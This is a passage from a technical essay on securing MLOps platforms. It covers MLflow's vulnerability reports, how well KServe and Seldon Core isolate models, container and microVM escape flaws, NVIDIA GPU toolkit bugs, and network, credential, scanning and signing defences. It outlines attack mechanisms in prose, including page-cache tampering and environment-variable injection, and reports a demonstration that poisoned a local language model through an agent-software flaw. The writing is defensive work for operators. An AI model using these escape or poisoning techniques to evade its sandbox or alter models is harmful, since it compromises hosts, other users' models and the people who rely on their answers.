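A product's CVE count also tends to rise when more researchers examine it. In 2023 Protect AI published a serious MLflow vulnerability and started a bounty program for open-source AI tools on huntr. According to Protect AI's *Hacking AI System Takeover Exploit in MLflow*, other people then began searching the same part of the code, and one of them reported a way around the first fix. The flaws were real, but researchers might not have found them so soon without the publicity and the money. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*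 state that a researcher whose report is validated receives a bounty and, where applicable, a CVE. A fair comparison with Jenkins would need to account for how many people were searching each product, and JFrog does not give those figures.

By 2026 many people were finding the same issues. huntr's *mlflow / mlflow* page lists 31 reports from 31 March to 30 April. huntr marked 24 of them as duplicates, three more were "not applicable", and the reporters closed the other four themselves. About a third of the duplicates concerned model loading. Two described the setting that lets a model specify its own loader module, and one of these was rated high and the other critical. HiddenLayer published a CVE for that behavior in September.

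Duplicates don't add to the CVE total if a CNA recognizes them, so 24 duplicates don't represent 24 separate flaws. They show how many people were looking at MLflow, and that several could find the same weakness within weeks.

Maintainers have started to reject these reports. MLflow's maintainers now close reports from bounty platforms without reading them, citing in their policy an excessive number of poor AI-generated submissions. They still accept private reports through GitHub. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Spark and many other open-source projects, made a similar decision about huntr, complaining in *huntr.com discontinued* that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Fewer reports could lead to fewer CVEs, even if MLflow's code is no safer.

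Which flaws appear also depends on the database. ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for mlflow in pypi* lists advisories from before and after June 2024 but none of HiddenLayer's eight loader flaws. It does list 13 critical or high-severity advisories from roughly the first eleven months of 2026. These include a default password that let attackers past the login and a way to start jobs without logging in. Such flaws are good evidence for JFrog's forecast of more security problems, because vendors can fix them without removing anything users need.

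## Isolating code that the platform is meant to run

Operators can't patch away or switch off a feature that their users need, but they can limit what the code it runs can reach. JFrog's test of malicious models on two serving platforms, KServe and Seldon Core, shows how much difference this makes.

### The same attack on KServe and Seldon Core

KServe ran each model in its own pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers. The malicious model that JFrog uploaded therefore could not reach the other models just by running code.

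On Seldon Core, where the models shared a container, malicious code could copy or alter them. An altered model can harm people who never load a model file themselves. In JFrog's example, a user asks a served model that has been altered for the best Python package for computer vision, and it recommends the attacker's remote-access tool.

Red Hat's KServe-based serving platform runs each model on its own dedicated server, according to Red Hat's *Deploying models*. KServe has also had an option called ModelMesh, which lets models share servers. An operator turns it on with one line in a model's configuration, as IBM Developer shows. KServe's *System Architecture Overview* for version 0.18 lists only two deployment modes, Standard and Knative. Operators of older clusters should check for the ModelMesh line before assuming that their models are separate.

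Seldon moved in the opposite direction, from a separate server for each model in version 1 of Seldon Core to shared servers in version 2, to reduce costs. JFrog's description of a shared container fits version 2, and Seldon's *Multi-Model Serving* describes sharing in that version as "enabled by design". A component called the Scheduler places each new model on a running server that has the right software and enough memory. A stranger's model can therefore share a server with a company's most valuable one without anyone choosing to put it there.

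Seldon Core 2 also lets a server accept more models than fit in its memory, by default up to 10 percent more. The server keeps the least recently used models on disk and reloads each one when somebody queries it. Those files are another possible target if the malicious model's process can write to them.

Separate servers can be expensive. Kubernetes allows at most 110 pods per machine, so Seldon's *What is Multi-Model Serving and How Does it Transform your ML Infrastructure?* calculates that 20,000 models in separate pods would need about 200 machines. Even with the smallest machines Google Cloud offers, that means at least 200 GB of memory, and Seldon thinks the real figure would be far higher. Seldon expects shared servers to need about a tenth as much memory, though this is a vendor's estimate, not a measurement. KServe's *Multi-model serving*, an older documentation page, also mentions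 the helper containers added to every pod, the limited supply of network addresses, and the price of GPUs.

KServe's Knative mode saves money by shutting down idle pods, but the next user has to wait for a pod to start. Seldon Core takes at least about 100 milliseconds to reload a model from disk.

Sharing a server is reasonable when one team made all the models and trusts them equally. Models from outside the company should have a separate server. Seldon's Scheduler matches each model to a server by the model's stated requirements, so an operator can presumably reserve a server for outside models.

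### Why an ordinary container is a weak boundary

Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which keeps them apart. Code that exploits a kernel flaw to gain full privileges can therefore escape its container. JFrog cites CVE-2022-0185 as an example of a flaw an attacker could exploit from a malicious model to escape a KServe pod.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that run untrusted code, one of which uses ordinary containers. Inside that product's container, the kernel version string matched the host's. Code in such a container can exploit any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, until someone patches the host.

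Attackers use old kernel flaws as well as new ones. According to the Taiwanese news site iThome's page on container escapes (*容器逃逸*), the US agency CISA warned in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a kernel flaw published four years earlier.

A newer flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), allows attacks on neighboring containers as well as on the host. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in an area of memory called the page cache, and containers built from the same base image can share these copies. Normally, a container that changes a shared file gets its own version. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that the flaw lets a program change four bytes at a time in the shared copy of any file it can read.

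In Im's demonstration, code in one pod altered a Python library file in the page cache, and a payment service in another pod loaded the altered version. The two pods used different images, but both images included the same Python files. The same overlap is plausible on a model-serving platform, where many servers may start from one standard Python image. A malicious model on an unpatched KServe machine might therefore compromise neighboring pods. Im also used the flaw to get full control of a host machine in Amazon's Kubernetes service.

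In September 2026, the security company DepthFirst released code that exploits another kernel flaw, CVE-2026-80521, to escape from a container. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that kernel developers had fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu had not shipped the fix by 23 September. For at least a day, then, anyone could download a working exploit for Ubuntu 26.04 while its users were waiting for an official update. Users could apply the kernel developers' patch themselves, but few data science teams are likely to do that.

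DepthFirst found the flaw with its own AI model, and a researcher at OpenAI independently reported it. DepthFirst concludes that AI has made kernel exploits so much easier to find that organizations should stop treating containers as a security boundary. This is sound advice for code from strangers, but a container still keeps an attacker without a kernel exploit from getting further than JFrog did on KServe. The Hacker News had no confirmed reports of attacks using CVE-2026-80521.

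Some escapes depend on how a container starts. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) describes three flaws in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker, Podman and Kubernetes. To exploit them, an attacker must start a container with unusual settings for mounting files. Users who can only upload a model to a ready-made server normally can't choose those settings, but those who can submit their own container to a pipeline server may be able to. Operators can prevent this by letting users supply a model or a training program but not the container it runs in.

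### Restricted privileges, gVisor and microVMs

Operators can make an ordinary container more secure by removing privileges its programs don't need. Programs use system calls to have the kernel do things, such as open a file. The Linux feature seccomp can block chosen system calls, so that a program can't use them to reach vulnerable parts of the kernel.

Since version 29.4.3, Docker Engine has by default blocked the type of connection to the kernel's cryptography code that the Copy Fail exploit needs (Docker, 2026). Few programs use this type of connection, and blocking it protects users whose Linux distribution has not yet fixed the kernel. The same approach would not work well against CVE-2026-80521, which involves the sockets that programs on one machine use to communicate. Docker and Kubernetes allow these sockets by default, and many legitimate programs would fail without them.

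Rootless containers also restrict privileges, because even the container's administrator is an ordinary user on the host. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a test of the Copy Fail exploit against the rootless containers that run automated jobs for GNOME, a Linux desktop project. The kernel blocked the exploit from gaining higher privileges. However, this result doesn't show that rootless containers prevent every use of the flaw, because Im's attack on a neighboring pod starts from a container with no special privileges.

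Kubernetes administrators set many of these restrictions in a security context, a group of settings attached to a pod. According to KServe's *Control Plane*, the platform adds security contexts automatically. Administrators should check the settings on a running pod, since a security context can be strict or permissive.

gVisor and microVMs put more between untrusted code and the host's kernel. gVisor is a program that acts as a substitute kernel. It handles a container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with a kernel of its own, so taking over that kernel doesn't give an attacker control of the host. Firecracker runs microVMs, and Kata Containers uses virtual machines to run Kubernetes pods. According to Im, gVisor and microVMs both stop Copy Fail, because the untrusted code no longer shares a page cache with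 the host.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested how many of 14 known kinds of kernel attack a program could begin from inside each product:

| Product | Type of isolation | Kinds of attack within reach, out of 14 | Filter on calls to the host's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | Allows 84 calls |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | Allows 55 calls |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | None |
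| Daytona | Ordinary container (runc) | 11 | None |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | On 32 of 33 threads |

On this measure, two of the microVM products did no better than the ordinary container. But the test shows only that a program can reach the relevant part of a kernel, not that an attack would succeed. In a microVM, that kernel may be the guest's own, and the attacker would still have to break out of the virtual machine. The results are more useful for comparing products of the same type, such as E2B and Arrakis, than for ranking microVMs against containers.

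The same study found large differences in how quickly products adopt security fixes. Developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a patch ready on the day they disclosed a flaw. Products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to move to a newer version. The default version of Firecracker in self-hosted E2B had not changed for 399 days. Ubuntu also declined to add fixes for the three runc flaws to its own runc package, calling the change too intrusive. Operators therefore need to check the version of the isolation software as well as the version of the product.

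libkrun, which microsandbox uses, has no published CVEs at all. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favor, because they found no academic study of it and no regular fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual input to look for crashes. Their caution is right for the same reason that MLflow's large number of CVEs doesn't prove it worse than Jenkins.

Even a microVM on a well-maintained machine depends on the host's kernel for some work, including networking. Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, offered a million dollars in a public challenge to break its sandboxes. The researcher Paulos Yibelo found a flaw, now called PwnEscape, in the Linux kernel's networking code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that code in Vercel's live sandboxes could use it to read about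 32 bytes of the host's memory with every packet sent. On test machines set up to match Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host with two packets and took full control of it.

Yibelo found no fault in Firecracker or in Vercel's settings. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had read a customer's files or secrets. Kernel developers have added a fix for the flaw. An attacker would need to be running code in a microVM to use it, but anyone allowed to upload a model that contains code can do that. MicroVMs are still a much stronger barrier than ordinary containers, but their operators have to keep patching the host.

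### Flaws in the software that connects GPUs

A container can't normally use the host machine's GPU. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives it access by running setup steps on the host with high privileges, so a bug in the toolkit can let a container take over the host. Operators who serve small models on CPUs don't need the toolkit and can avoid this risk.

AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes CVE-2024-0132, which affects NVIDIA Container Toolkit 1.16.1 and earlier. The toolkit checked something about a container before using it, and a malicious container image could change what had been checked in between to gain access to the host's files. iThome reports that NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and CVE-2025-23359 followed in early 2025.

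The cloud security company Wiz, which had reported the 2024 flaw, found another the next year. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's setup programs accepted environment variables from the container image. One such variable tells Linux to load an extra library into a program before it starts. An attacker could set this variable in an image that contained a malicious library, and the setup program would load the library with full privileges on the host. Defining the image took three lines. NVIDIA fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8 and told people who could not upgrade how to turn off the setup step.

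In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another flaw in the toolkit, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). It affects every version up to 1.19.0 and again involves a gap between checking something and using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the fixed version and lists no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards.

The attacks of 2024 and 2025 need a malicious container image, and a model file can't change the image in which the server loads it. The attacks are most dangerous in cloud services and pipeline servers that let customers run their own images on shared GPUs. Wiz advises such services to assume that containers will fail and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

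Containers that use a GPU also depend on NVIDIA's drivers. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws on 30 September 2026 in its drivers and in the software that divides a GPU among virtual machines. The drivers had 98 of these flaws, 63 of which NVIDIA rated as high severity. Not all of the flaws help an attacker escape from a container, but an operator of GPU servers has more to patch than the kernel and the container software.

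Some weaknesses are in the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits change in cells nearby. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes such an attack on the memory of NVIDIA workstation GPUs. It worked even with error correction turned on, and on one model it gave the researchers full control of the host. A software update can't replace vulnerable memory chips, so it is safest not to let untrusted code share such a card with anything valuable.

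### Limits on networks, credentials and shared clusters

Even if a malicious job cannot escape its virtual machine, it can still send data to the internet, attack other servers on the company network or use any password it finds. Vercel points out that code can get out of its sandbox through a single overlooked network path, and argues that a microVM also needs network controls on the host.

A model server mostly receives queries and returns answers, so an operator can block nearly all the connections it tries to open. This would have stopped the models in JFrog's Seldon Core scenario from reaching the attacker's server, but it would not have stopped the attacker from altering them. It would also keep miners like those on the Ray clusters from downloading new instructions. A patient attacker who is allowed to query a malicious model could still get data out by having the model hide it in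 its answers.

Training jobs are harder to restrict because they download packages and datasets. The operator can allow a short list of addresses, but a job can still send data out through any allowed site that accepts uploads. A company can avoid most of this risk by keeping its own copies of the packages and datasets its jobs need. The rules should also cover internal addresses, since many MLOps servers accept commands from anyone on the company network.

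Network rules can also have bugs. NVIDIA's OpenShell provides sandboxes for AI agents and can restrict which web addresses a program may contact. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that a program could bypass these restrictions on Linux by disguising a path in the address. NVIDIA fixed this in August 2026, along with a critical flaw that let code escape the sandbox.

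Credentials deserve at least as much attention. A job often needs a password or access key to fetch a model or dataset. In IBM Developer's example, the configuration of a served model names the stored credential to use. If that credential gives access to all of the company's storage, any malicious model that obtains it has the same access. A safer credential lets the job read only the files it needs and expires when the job ends, so someone who steals it has little to gain and little time to use it. Ray's shared token isn't restricted to the files a job needs and doesn't expire when the job ends.

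Most programs that use a model registry only need to read from it. A server that fetches models for production doesn't need to change them, and neither does a data scientist who is trying out a colleague's work. With read-only credentials, code on the server or the data scientist's machine could copy the models but not infect them. People who publish models need to write to the registry, but not to overwrite other people's models. Operators can go further and let only the training pipeline publish, so that no laptop holds a credential that can change a production model.

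Giving each user a separate cluster, as H2O.ai recommends for H2O-3, protects colleagues from each other even when the server has no per-user permissions. This also suits Ray when its users would otherwise share a token. However, clusters sit idle when their users are not working, which is expensive if they include GPUs. Separate clusters also give little protection if they all use the same storage credentials.

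### What a malicious job can do without escaping

Isolation can't keep a job away from the data it needs. A program that trains a model on medical records has to read those records, and a malicious version can read them too. Network rules make it harder to send the records out, but the program could store some of them in the finished model, which someone will later copy out of the sandbox.

Isolation also doesn't make a model's answers correct. A fraud detector that an attacker has altered to approve payments from certain accounts can do so inside even the strictest virtual machine, without running any unexpected code. Using a model format that can't carry code doesn't prevent this either, because the harm comes from the model's learned weights. Operators have to test models for this kind of tampering and control who can change them.

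In August 2026, researchers altered a model in this way on a user's own machine. They used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, software for running AI agents, to reach Ollama, a program that runs language models locally. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), the attack used DNS rebinding, as the browser attack on Ray did, and the change to the model's behavior persisted. NVIDIA has patched the flaw, but the patch doesn't restore a model that has already been altered.

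The most serious gap is that a model can leave the sandbox and run again elsewhere. JFrog's attack on a company registry works this way, and JFrog compares it to a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. An operator can interrupt the attack at several points:

| Step in the attack | What can stop it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A data scientist loads a malicious model | Loading it in a virtual machine without personal files | The user gives the virtual machine access to their home folder |
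| Its code finds a password for the registry | Keeping registry passwords off machines that load outside models | The registry has no login, or has an unpatched flaw |
| The attacker infects the stored models | Read-only access, or permission to change only one's own models | The victim's job includes publishing everyone's models |
| Colleagues and servers load the newest version | Checking signatures, or loading a fixed version that nobody can overwrite | The attacker can also sign models |

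Requesting a fixed version number is the easiest of these measures. JFrog's attack spreads quickly because people and programs routinely request the latest version of a model. If a production server requests version 12 and the registry prevents anyone from replacing it, an infected version 13 does no harm until somebody approves it.

### The data scientist's own machine

The more robust platforms in JFrog's study ran pipelines and served models in containers. JFrog's attack starts when a data scientist loads a malicious model in a notebook, which often has no such isolation. The model may then gain access to source code, cloud keys, saved browser logins and the registry password that the attack depends on.

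Isolation is also less convenient on a laptop. Data scientists want to open a model next to their own data, try it for a few minutes and move on to another. They are likely to skip any step that makes this much slower, so providing a ready-made isolated environment will probably work better than telling them to build their own. One option is a notebook server in a virtual machine, with a copy of the test data, no access to the internal network and no stored passwords.

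Sandboxes can also run on the laptop itself. Docker Sandboxes gives code access to a workspace folder and is supposed to block access to the user's other files. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes a flaw that let code read and change files outside that folder on a Mac. Docker fixed it in version 0.42.0, and The Hacker News had no reports of attacks. A user with the old version was still better off than one with no sandbox, since an attacker would have needed to know about the flaw and prepare for it.

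If a data scientist makes their whole home folder the workspace, a malicious model can read their passwords even when the sandbox works perfectly. It can also change a script that the data scientist will later run outside the sandbox. Using a new folder containing only copies of the necessary files avoids both problems.

A sensible rule for a busy team is to open files normally if their format carries no code, as with Safetensors, and to use the sandbox for pickle files and any model that comes with its own Python code.

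### Scanning and signing

JFrog recommends that companies working with unsafe formats scan their models, either before accepting them or at regular intervals. A scanner such as picklescan searches a model file for functions that an attacker might use. It can catch careless attacks before anyone loads the file, and it requires little effort from data scientists if the registry runs it automatically.

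A clean scan is much weaker evidence than a warning. A scanner that searches for suspicious names can miss a function that a pickle file refers to by number, and one that reads only pickle files would miss the Python file in HiddenLayer's 2026 attack on MLflow. Scanners also raise false alarms, because legitimate models saved with cloudpickle contain code too. Scanning is useful for rejecting known attacks, but a pickle file from an unknown source still needs to be loaded in a sandbox after it passes.

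Companies also scan container images and disks, but neither scan detects a Copy Fail attack, because the attacker changes only the copy of a file in the machine's memory, not the file on disk. Im lists both kinds of scanner, and tools that watch files for changes, as ineffective against the attack. In principle, software that checks the memory of running programs could detect the change.

Signing lets users detect a changed model without recognizing the attack. In JFrog's attack, the infected models in the registry would fail a signature check, which would protect colleagues and servers if they refused to load models without a valid signature.

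The protection depends on where the company keeps the signing key. If data scientists sign models on their laptops, malicious code on a laptop may be able to sign its own changes. A separate signing server is safer, but it should sign only models that a trusted pipeline has produced or a person has reviewed. Otherwise an attacker can send it an infected model to sign.

A signature protects a model file only until the server checks it. On Seldon Core, a malicious model could alter another model in the same container after the second model had passed the check and loaded into memory. Protecting a running model therefore requires separate containers or virtual machines.
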